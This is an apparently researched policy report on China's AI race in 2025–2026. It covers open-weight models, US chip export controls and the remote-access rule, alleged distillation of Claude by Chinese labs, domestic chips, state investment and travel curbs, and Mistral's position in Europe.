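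Weak demand for paid software better explains the open releases of 2025. Luong notes that Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software. The market for online access to models was still small, so a developer gave up little revenue by publishing its weights. Weak demand explains less about 2026, when paid use grew rapidly and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai still released strong open models. By then, a company that closed its models risked losing programmers to competitors that stayed open.

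A shortage of chips gives startups another reason to release open weights. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have had to limit access to their own services, but foreign hosts can run their models on chips that Chinese companies have trouble buying. The models can then spread without using the developer's computing power. This reason applies less to Alibaba, because it has its own cloud and its most downloaded models are small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

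Open weights therefore spread mainly because of competition between companies, and government support helped. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) credits openness with winning Chinese developers trust and worldwide adoption "at the cost of revenue." Developers give up more revenue as more customers become willing to pay. If the export rules also slow the publication of the largest models, more developers may do what Alibaba did in November and sell access to their best model while giving away smaller ones.

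## How do chip controls and distillation limits affect the race?

Chinese developers rely heavily on American chips, which the US government has made harder for them to get since 2022. They could still rent these chips in data centers abroad until November 2026, when a new rule restricted that too. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to stop competitors from training on their models' answers. Anonymous sources link both the rule and these efforts to delays at Z.ai and Moonshot AI. The chip controls have pushed Chinese developers to design more efficient models, but seem to have slowed the companies more than helped them.

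### US controls from 2022 to early 2026

The US Commerce Department introduced the first broad chip controls on October 7, 2022. They covered advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment, according to *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the department that licenses exports.

At first, BIS restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links, for Chinese customers, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, which brought the H800 under the controls. It also added a limit on performance density (computing power relative to the chip's area) and extended the license requirement to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Mondaq's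 *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip's processor, to its export controls. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024), the purpose was to delay advanced AI in China and hold back the country's chip industry, which needs the same memory.

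The US then loosened some limits. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). In December 2025 it allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, which is less advanced than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese buyers in return for a share of the sales.

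The US Bureau of Industry and Security had normally refused licenses for these chip exports to China. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that practice with case-by-case review. Under the new policy, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and an independent laboratory must check every shipment (Federal Register, 2026).

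### Beijing's own limits on Nvidia chips

China's government then stopped its companies from buying the chips Washington had just made available. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and others had ordered more than 2 million H200s for over $50 billion, according to DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026). In mid-January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had instructions to tell companies not to buy them. It was unclear whether this was a formal ban or how long it would last.

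Data centers received about 2.008 million AI accelerators of all kinds in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times, so the H200s on order would have matched six months of supply. The companies committed $50 billion to American chips, while the government gave priority to building up Chinese suppliers. At least some of China's shortage of computing power in 2026 was therefore Beijing's choice.

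### What does the November 2026 rule cover?

The earlier controls applied to shipments of chips, and Chinese companies could still rent computing power in other countries, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. Many did. In January 2025 the analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He added that Malaysia had gained about three gigawatts of data center capacity within a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. Three gigawatts was roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024.

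A BIS rule on such "remote access" took effect on November 19, 2026. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that advanced American chips will go to a foreign data center that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or any of 21 other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The rule reaches further than new shipments:

- Chips already installed abroad can need a new authorization if the data center starts using them for a large Chinese customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
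- A data center also needs a license to train or supply models for Chinese companies above the threshold, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).
- American companies that run data centers abroad get no exemption from this part of the rule, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The one notable exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

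BIS also now requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates.

#### How much is 750 chips?

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. It takes about 760 H100s to reach 12 million, so press reports give the threshold as roughly 750 H100s. Data centers that share work count as one.

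That is enough to serve a small model or run experiments, but too little to train a leading one in a reasonable time. DeepSeek used 2.66 million chip-hours to pre-train V3, which would take 750 chips about five months. At the same speed, V4-Pro would take 14 months. Kimi K3 would take about two and a half years if Moonshot AI trained it on as much text as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

#### The 90-day period

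Data centers that already supply more than this amount to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license to continue. Counting from November 19, that period ends on February 17, 2027. Some rented capacity may therefore remain available until then, or longer if BIS grants licenses.

The rule may face a court challenge. BIS used to advise companies that export rules did not cover providing computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, that would have given it authority over remote access. WilmerHale therefore considers it unclear whether BIS has the legal power to impose every part of the rule.

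### What delays have the limits caused?

The main evidence is a Reuters report from late November 2026, published in The Business Times. Its sources for the delays are all anonymous, and neither Z.ai nor Moonshot AI commented.

Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but did not, according to two people. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which the company released instead. One of them said that the delay was partly due to stronger safeguards against distillation, and that the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

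The rule cannot have caused the original delay, because Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in the month the rule took effect, and training a model that size takes much longer than a month. Tom's Hardware also reports a delay at Z.ai and blames it on a chip shortage, but it cites Reuters, so it is not separate confirmation.

Moonshot AI is more exposed to the rule because it rents chips for training and prefers foreign providers. Its last three major releases, from Kimi K2 to K3, came six months apart. The company expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to a person who knows its operations. Kimi K4 could then arrive around mid-2027. The person said capacity in China could not make up for the loss.

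A longer interval between releases would increase the measured lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. If a model is L months behind at release and the next comes T months later, the developer's lag grows from L to L + T in the meantime and averages L + T/2. Lengthening the interval from six months to 12 therefore adds three months to the average lag and six to the maximum. The effect on China's overall lag would be smaller, because other developers release models in between.

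Other reports suggest the rule is having an effect. The Information reported that Moonshot had dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries named in the rule, and Bloomberg found that data centers in the region now had spare capacity.

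### What can distillation supply?

Distillation gives a developer that is behind worked answers to difficult tasks, which would otherwise be slow and expensive to obtain. For example, a model that learns to repair software only by trial and error will fail nearly all the hardest tasks at first and learn little from them. If a stronger model has already solved those tasks, the developer can train its own model on the solutions. A strong model can also grade answers and write new practice tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that a competitor can use distillation to gain powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them independently.

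American developers use distillation too. Elon Musk has said that his company distilled OpenAI's models when it developed Grok and that the practice is widespread.

Distillation replaces only part of the work of building a model. The developer must still pre-train the model to give it broad knowledge, which takes far more text than anyone could collect from a competitor's chatbot. For example, 190 million answers of 2,000 tokens each would total 380 billion tokens, about 1 percent of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. The developer also needs chips to train the model and serve it to users.

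A student model that only imitates its teacher is also unlikely to become much better than it. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the ATOM study of open models, told TechCrunch that results near the frontier now require complex reinforcement learning with enormous computing power, according to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg (2026). In reinforcement learning, the developer has to generate and score its own model's attempts.

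### What do American companies allege?

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In June it told US senators that Alibaba had generated nearly 29 million more between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

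Its September report raised the total to nearly 200 million. The table gives the counts from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that the counts cover three full months.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
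| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | | About 190 million | |

The totals cover periods of such different lengths that ranking the companies by them is misleading. DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average was more than three times as high.

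Alibaba's count is also far higher than in June, by 122 million exchanges. These would have taken at least 40 days at the peak rate Anthropic reports, nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic had therefore probably linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba by September, as well as finding new activity.

The companies did not use every exchange as a training example. Anthropic says that Z.ai used most of its 3.4 million exchanges to clean up data it had already collected, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers. The counts therefore measure how heavily the companies used Claude, but not how much their models improved as a result.

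OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025 and made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. The US government supports these claims. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six Chinese developers and called distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, according to Shepard's *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026).

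Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in limiting these competitors, and outsiders cannot check their account data. But Anthropic's report gives detailed counts and dates for each company, so large-scale distillation seems more likely than not to have taken place. The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese developers' strategy is much harder to support.

### Did distillation produce Kimi K3?

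Kimi K3 is the best-documented case of alleged distillation. Soon after its release in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had built it by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable. He published no evidence, and several researchers objected (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a copy of an existing model. He told National Business Daily (2026) that the improvement came mainly from original changes to the architecture. He also credited a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training. He said it lets Moonshot train on 20 trillion tokens and get the results of 40 trillion, which would halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Moonshot could still have used some of Claude's answers, since Huang was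 describing only the main source of K3's ability.

There are good reasons to doubt that distillation explains most of K3's performance:

- **Time:** Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, told TechCrunch that Fable had been public only since July 1, about two weeks before K3 came out. Artificial Analysis had tested Fable in June, so some people had access earlier, but a few more weeks would still be very short for collecting data and training such a large model.
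- **Performance:** By Moonshot's own tests, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on most benchmarks. Imitation of Opus alone would be unlikely to produce that result.
- **A competitor's opinion:** Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI, criticized K3 for undermining the income of frontier developers but accepted that distillation could not account for its performance.

However, Moonshot's K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found this in a significant share of its answers, according to the Russian news site The Insider (2026). This suggests that K3's training data contained text written by Claude. Moonshot could have collected that text directly or found some of it on the public web, and the finding does not show how much the text helped K3.

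Anthropic's September report is consistent with Moonshot having used answers from a model older than Fable. The campaigns it describes targeted the Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it mentions was abandoned by Z.ai. Moonshot may therefore have used answers from Opus to speed up its work without depending on them for most of K3's ability.

The recent delays also suggest that distillation matters. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards against distillation at Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed the company's development, and that it had turned to models from Google and Meta for training data. Most plausibly, distillation saves Chinese developers months of post-training, while their own research and computing power determine how good the models can become.

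### Can Chinese chips train leading models?

Chinese chips can train large models. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0, one of the largest Chinese models, on a cluster of 50,000 of them. China Telecom used 8,192 Huawei Ascend 910C chips and Huawei's software framework, MindSpore, for the whole training process of its much smaller Xing4.1-Preview. ByteDance has confirmed that it also pre-trained its Seed-OSS open models on Chinese chips, according to Global Times.

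In principle, China Telecom's cluster could handle a much larger job. Each 910C chip is rated at roughly 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Sustaining 30 percent of that speed, 8,192 of them could pre-train V4-Pro in about two months.

Reaching that speed in practice takes a lot of engineering. During training, thousands of chips adjust the same parameters and must exchange results after every batch, so a single failure or slow link can delay all of them. The 910C is also relatively weak at vector operations, the simpler calculations between the large matrix multiplications. Engineers from China Telecom and Huawei made training 15 to 30 percent faster by adapting the model's design and the training software to the chip.

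None of these examples shows that Chinese chips can train a frontier model. LongCat-2.0 has never been the leading Chinese model on Epoch AI's index. The accounts of successful runs come from a state-run newspaper, which has little reason to report failed ones.

Better evidence should come soon. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said on November 19 that the company was already training its next generation of Qwen on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, but it has not disclosed the scale or results, according to OhmyNews. People in the industry say DeepSeek will start pre-training on Huawei's new Ascend 950DT around the end of the year.

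### Serving on Chinese chips

Chinese chips are already more competitive for running models than for training them. To serve a model, an operator can divide users among many small groups of chips, so a failure affects only some users, and the chips do not have to stay synchronized across the whole data center. DW reported in January 2026 that DeepSeek's tests found an earlier Ascend 910 chip had about 60 percent of the H100's performance when running models, while Chinese chips were much further behind in training.

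On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve models on Ascend chips. In the operating data it published that day, half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each user received about 138 tokens per second. These responses are fast for long inputs, although nearly all the input was already in the cache. Other companies can now use the software, which removes part of the work of switching from Nvidia.

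Chip specifications help explain why serving is the easier task. The table compares the upcoming Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's Rubin R200, using figures from Tom's Hardware.

| | Ascend 950DT | Rubin R200 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 2 quadrillion | 35–50 quadrillion | 18 to 25 times |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB | 2 times |
| Memory bandwidth per second | 4 TB | 19.2–22 TB | About 5 times |
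| Link to other chips, per second | 2 TB | 2.6 TB | 1.3 times |

Generating text often depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic, so the fivefold difference in bandwidth matters most for that task. Pre-training depends much more on arithmetic, where the difference is at least about 18-fold. A developer can compensate by adding chips, but then needs more power, more links between them and more effort to keep them all working.

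### How much computing power can China supply itself?

Published figures do not clearly show how many chips China makes. The 2.008 million accelerators shipped in the first half of 2026 include foreign ones, and Global Times says only that the domestic share keeps rising. According to DW, Huawei cannot make as many chips as Nvidia sells. American limits on chipmaking equipment and memory make it harder to expand production.

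China's total AI computing capacity is nevertheless large and growing quickly. It reached 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year. That equals about 2.6 million H100s if officials measured it in 16-bit operations. But the total includes imported chips and is spread across many owners and uses. To train a model, a startup needs thousands of fast chips in one place for months, and the national total does not show how many such clusters are available to rent. A shortage of them may be why Moonshot reportedly cannot replace its overseas capacity at home.

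### Did the controls make Chinese developers more efficient?

The shortage influenced some designs. MiniMax's founder said the company redesigned M4 because computing power was scarce. Alibaba developed Qwen4-Max to use fewer tokens, which lets the same chips serve more customers. In tests of agents, Qwen4-Max cut tokens per attempt by nearly half and cost 58 percent less per task.

Chinese developers' efficiency gains do not show that the controls helped them overall. American developers also have strong reasons to save computing power, and they have become more efficient without facing export controls. When a Chinese developer publishes a better method, an American company can use it with many more chips. Efficiency reduces the disadvantage of having few chips, but an efficient developer would still do better with more.

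The companies' own behavior also suggests that chip scarcity was not an advantage. They ordered $50 billion worth of H200s and rented chips abroad to escape it.

Without the chip controls, Chinese models might well have lagged the frontier by less. They have trailed it by an average of about seven months since 2023, and the controls were in force throughout. The gap in training compute grew over much of that period, so Chinese developers must have made up for the difference somehow. Efficient design was one way, but they could also rent American chips and learn from American models' answers.

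US chip controls are only one cause of the difference in computing power. Chinese laboratories also had much less money than Anthropic or OpenAI, and Beijing itself blocked some chip purchases. These causes are hard to separate using data from the past three years.

The next year should be a better test, because renting chips and distilling models are both becoming harder. If efficiency was the main reason Chinese developers kept up, their releases should return to the usual schedule and stay about as close to the frontier. If Kimi K4 doesn't arrive until mid-2027, and GLM-5.5 and other large models are also late or weaker than expected, access to American chips and models probably mattered more than their developers have acknowledged.

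## What part does the Chinese state play?

China's central government sets goals for AI and increasingly limits what leading developers may do with their staff, shares and technology. Cities and provinces provide much of the practical help, such as vouchers for computing time. Private companies still choose which models to build. State investors put large sums into DeepSeek, the best-known laboratory, only after it had succeeded.

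### National plans

Luong traces current policy to the AI development plan of 2017, which encouraged the use of AI in manufacturing, health care, transport, public administration and the military. Lin writes in *Forged in a Knife Fight* (2026) that China's aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030 comes up in practically every briefing to the US Congress on the subject.

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched the "AI Plus" program. It made widespread use of AI the main aim of national policy and set targets for science, industry, public services, government and international cooperation. The draft five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continued the support for open-source AI that began in 2017.

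These plans focus more on using AI throughout the economy than on building the most capable model, as the American foreign policy institute FPRI (2025) also observes. Narrower programs fund particular technologies. One government notice, translated by Georgetown University's research center CSET, lists 22 computing technologies on which officials wanted progress by 2026 and for which companies and research institutes could apply for subsidies.

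Official priorities do not always produce quick results. In 2020 the Communist Party's leadership formally classed data as a factor of production, alongside land, labor, capital and technology. Five years later, Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie wrote in the People's Daily that China's high-quality data were still fragmented and had become a leading bottleneck for Chinese models. Qian thinks people who worry about China's progress in AI often mistake such ambitions for achievements.

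### What do cities and provinces pay for?

The best-documented form of local support is the computing voucher. A company rents chips in a data center, and the local government pays part of the bill. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* lists Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Chengdu, Ningbo and the provinces of Henan and Shandong among the places that offer vouchers.

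Shenzhen's figures in the table come from the South China Morning Post's *Chinese cities offer subsidies to boost access to the computing power*. Shanghai's come from Notebookcheck's *China expands AI subsidies with computing power vouchers to boost SME adoption* and Yicai Global (2026). The last row describes a program in a Beijing development zone and comes from the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers* (2026).

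| Place | What the program subsidizes | Amount | Largest share of the cost covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | Renting computing power to train models | 500 million yuan a year | 50% |
| Shanghai | Renting computing power | About 600 million yuan | 80% |
| Shanghai, from July 2026 | Renting computing power for AI in manufacturing | Subsidies of up to 40 million yuan | No figure |
| Beijing E-Town, from July 2026 | Buying access to models | No figure | 65% |

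Shanghai also offers about 100 million yuan for data and model training. Hangzhou, home to Alibaba and DeepSeek, has invested in open-source AI, according to Luong, who gives no precise amount.

These programs are too small to pay for a leading model. Early vouchers were worth $140,000 to $280,000 each, according to a Financial Times report summarized by OODA Loop. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, $280,000 pays for 140,000 chip-hours, about 5 percent of what V3's training took. That is enough to adapt an existing model but not to pre-train a large one. Shanghai's maximum of 40 million yuan ($5.9 million) would cover the published cost of V3's training, but Z.ai spent 54 times as much on research and development in the first half of 2026. Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, said vouchers help with cost but not with the scarcity of chips.

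Beijing E-Town's "model vouchers" instead subsidize developers' customers. Customers choose the model and its developer gains the sale, so officials do not have to guess which developer will succeed.

Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, provinces with cheap power, have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half, Luong reports. If a chip and its cooling use 2 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, halving the bill saves 10 cents an hour, or 5 percent of a $2 hourly rental price.

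Governments also invest in AI companies. According to PitchBook figures in JawaPos' *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026), government-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than 10 each year before 2018. The count covers the whole AI industry, including companies that do not build models.

Cities also commonly offer startups cheap office space and buy AI services for their own use. The leading developers probably get only a small part of their income from public contracts. Even Z.ai, whose installations on customers' own computers appeal to public bodies, now earns most of its revenue online.

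### How does rivalry between cities multiply developers?

The leading developers are spread across four cities. ByteDance, Baidu, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are in Beijing, MiniMax and StepFun in Shanghai, Alibaba and DeepSeek in Hangzhou, and Tencent and Huawei in Shenzhen. A successful AI company brings a city jobs, tax revenue and prestige, so each local government has a reason to support its own companies. A dozen local governments with separate budgets can easily back a dozen similar startups, whereas a single national fund might back two or three.

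The city of Beijing advertises that it ranks first in the country in registered models. Its July 2026 policy requires each district to choose a priority area for using AI agents, according to the Beijing Municipal Government.

This rivalry probably creates more companies that adapt existing models than companies that develop their own. The Beijing Municipal Government reports that it had registered 201 models by January 2026. Companies had developed 92 of them independently and made the other 109 by further training a model that was already registered. Vouchers worth a few hundred thousand dollars suit this further training. Recent entrants that train very large models, such as Meituan and Xiaomi, need them less.

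### Have officials limited the price war?

Chinese officials use the word "involution" for competition that wastes resources without making companies more productive, often with companies selling below cost. On February 13, 2026, the State Administration for Market Regulation summoned Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Meituan, JD.com and ByteDance's Douyin and told them to rein in promotions that prolong price wars, according to Newsit's *Η Κίνα καλεί την Alibaba και άλλες πλατφόρμες* (2026).

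The order may have covered AI. It came four days before Lunar New Year, and Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had budgeted billions of yuan to attract chatbot users over the holiday. The Russian business site vc.ru said the order applied to AI companies too, but Newsit's account of the official statement mentions only online platforms.

Developers kept cutting prices. DeepSeek cut the price of V4 Pro by 75 percent in late May, and Tencent Cloud halved its price for MiniMax-M3 in June, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026). In mid-June, four months after the summons, Jiang's *AI for less* (2026) reported that the price war was getting worse.

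The average domestic price nevertheless rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, Global Times reports, citing the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The figures are adjusted for different billing methods. Tencent Cloud raised prices for its core models by more than 430 percent in March, and ByteDance doubled the price of its Doubao model in June. Regulators probably had little to do with the increases. Cui Tingting of the research company IDC attributed cloud companies' price changes to supply shortages, according to The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China*.

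The regulator promised stricter enforcement in September. Its vice minister, Shu Wei, said officials would investigate the costs and inspect the prices of companies engaged in "malicious low-price competition", according to Global Times' *China's top market regulator to curb 'involution-style' competition* (2026). The policy covers the whole economy from 2026 to 2030. If officials apply it to AI, they will have to distinguish models that are cheap to run from models sold at a loss. DeepSeek could probably defend its prices, which reportedly leave it a gross profit, but the internet companies would find it harder to defend free chatbots.

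### How much of DeepSeek does the state own?

The national AI fund contributed about 980 million of the roughly 51 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised in its first round of outside investment, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). The largest investor was DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, South China Morning Post reported in June 2026. In May, before the deal was final, Fortune (2026) had reported that the government's main chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, was leading the round.

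State investors supplied about 27 percent of the 105.5 billion yuan in DeepSeek's second round, in October, compared with 2 percent in June, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as summarized by DoNews. They included China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and two investment banks, CICC and CITIC Securities, and each put in between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan. China Telecom, which trains its own models, now owns part of a competitor.

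At the October valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, the state's investments in the two rounds come to a little under 5 percent of DeepSeek. The state's share may be higher if some of the private funds also manage public money.

These shares give investors almost no formal control, because the national AI fund is the only outside investor with voting rights. Some state investors stayed out of the second round for this reason, and those who joined could negotiate hardly any of the terms, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*.

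State money has reached other laboratories too. JawaPos reports that Moonshot AI and StepFun each raised hundreds of millions of dollars from a mix of state and other Chinese investors, but it does not give the state's share.

### Limits on sales, investment and travel

The clearest use of state power in 2026 was China's decision to block Meta's purchase of Manus, a startup that makes an AI agent. Manus's parent company began in China and moved to Singapore in 2025, and Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion. In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, blocked the deal under China's rules for reviewing foreign investment. It gave no detailed reasons, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports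 that Manus told users in August that it was becoming independent again and would delete some of the data they had created since the sale. The case shows that the Chinese state can still act against a company that has moved its headquarters abroad.

Officials also became warier of American investors. In April, Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other regulators had told Moonshot AI and StepFun to refuse American money unless the government approved it. According to The Indian Express' *China to curb US investment in tech companies*, ByteDance needed clearance before its shareholders could sell to American investors. Reuters' *China does not make tech firms reject foreign investment, NDRC says* reports the NDRC's response that it had "never required" technology companies to reject foreign investment. This denial doesn't rule out the reported policy, because requiring approval is not the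 same as banning investment.

Some researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now need permission to travel abroad, according to anonymous sources cited in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The sources said that officials choose people for their importance to the country and not just their seniority. By September the requirement also covered the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that new national rules, which took effect on September 15, allow exit bans on anyone officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security.

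The travel limits may keep some knowledge in China, but they could also cause Chinese laboratories to lose staff. A young engineer who expects to need permission to travel later has a reason to leave before becoming important enough to need it, and a Chinese researcher in California has another reason not to return.

The government may restrict the models themselves next. In July, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The Commerce Ministry proposed its export rules for very large models three months later.

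### Does the state direct the race?

Some accounts present China's AI industry as directed by the state. Luong, for example, calls government policy a blueprint for "state-directed open AI." In other accounts, private companies lead and the government follows.

DeepSeek's history fits the second account better. Liang started the company with money from his hedge fund and refused outside investors for years. State investors put money in more than a year after R1 made the company famous, and they accepted terms that gave them no votes. If officials had been choosing the winners, they should have invested before R1. The regulator also failed to stop price cuts in the spring, which suggests that companies make their own commercial decisions.

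But DeepSeek is only one company, and it may owe something to the state despite its private origin. Public universities train most of China's researchers, and Z.ai began at one of them. Subsidies have also helped many smaller companies that build on the leading models.

The events of 2026 suggest that the government does more than follow companies' lead. It prevented or restricted their efforts to sell themselves to Meta, take American money, send staff abroad and buy the Nvidia chips they had ordered. Developers must also complete a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before they offer a chatbot to the public.

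Companies appear to lead on research, products and prices, while the state controls what crosses the border, including people, capital and chips. Its power over the companies grew in 2026 largely because they had become valuable enough to protect. That power could grow further if state investors gained voting rights in the laboratories or officials began deciding which laboratories received scarce chips.

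### Is electricity an advantage?

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but only about half as much per person because its population is about four times as large. Qian notes that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity.

Even so, power is unlikely to be the main limit on Chinese developers. DeepSeek's planned data centers, including a large site in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, will use about a gigawatt, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). At 2 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt would run 500,000 chips. They would use about 9 terawatt-hours a year, less than 0.1 percent of the roughly 10,000 that China generates. But 500,000 chips is a quarter of the AI accelerators delivered to Chinese data centers in the first half of 2026.

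Cheap power helps make up for inefficient chips. Suppose a group of Chinese chips needs 6 kilowatts for work that one Nvidia chip does with 2. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the Chinese chips cost 40 cents an hour more to power. If their developer pays half that price, they cost only 10 cents an hour more than an Nvidia chip running at the full price. The developer still has to obtain several chips in place of one, along with the memory they need. Qian therefore considers the supply of advanced chips and memory the tighter limit.

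DeepSeek's own figures for V4.1 Flash in December suggest that electricity costs equal only about 1 percent of revenue. They cast doubt on an unnamed industry insider's claim to Global Times in June that the company's prices were approaching the cost of the electricity needed to generate the tokens.

Cheap power has not guaranteed customers for data centers. Despite the discounts, those in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were using only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity in mid-2025. Demand for computing has risen sharply since then, so they may be busier now. But training a leading model requires thousands of fast, closely linked chips, so a laboratory cannot do it on scattered older ones.

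## Why have Europe and the UK produced fewer leading models?

Europe has produced fewer leading models than China mainly because far fewer European companies can afford to train them. China has several rich internet companies that fund models from their other businesses, and Europe has none of similar size. Mistral AI in Paris is the only independent European developer whose general-purpose models come close to the best Chinese open ones. The UK's strongest laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. Limited computing capacity and a shortage of capital for growing companies make the problem worse. Electricity prices and the EU's AI Act matter much less.

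### Mistral AI

Arthur Mensch, formerly of DeepMind, founded Mistral in 2023 with former Meta researchers Timothée Lacroix and Guillaume Lample, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026). In September 2026 the company raised €3 billion (about $3.5 billion) at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung led the round, the largest equity investment yet in a European technology company, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. More than 125 large companies use Mistral's technology, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC.

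Mistral earns about as much as the Chinese startups. Its annualized revenue passed $400 million in February 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier (PYMNTS, *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*). The company expects annual recurring revenue to exceed $1 billion this year (Mint, *Mistral's €3 billion open AI bet*). Moonshot AI was earning at about that rate in October, and MiniMax was a little below it in August. Investors still value Moonshot at about twice as much as Mistral.

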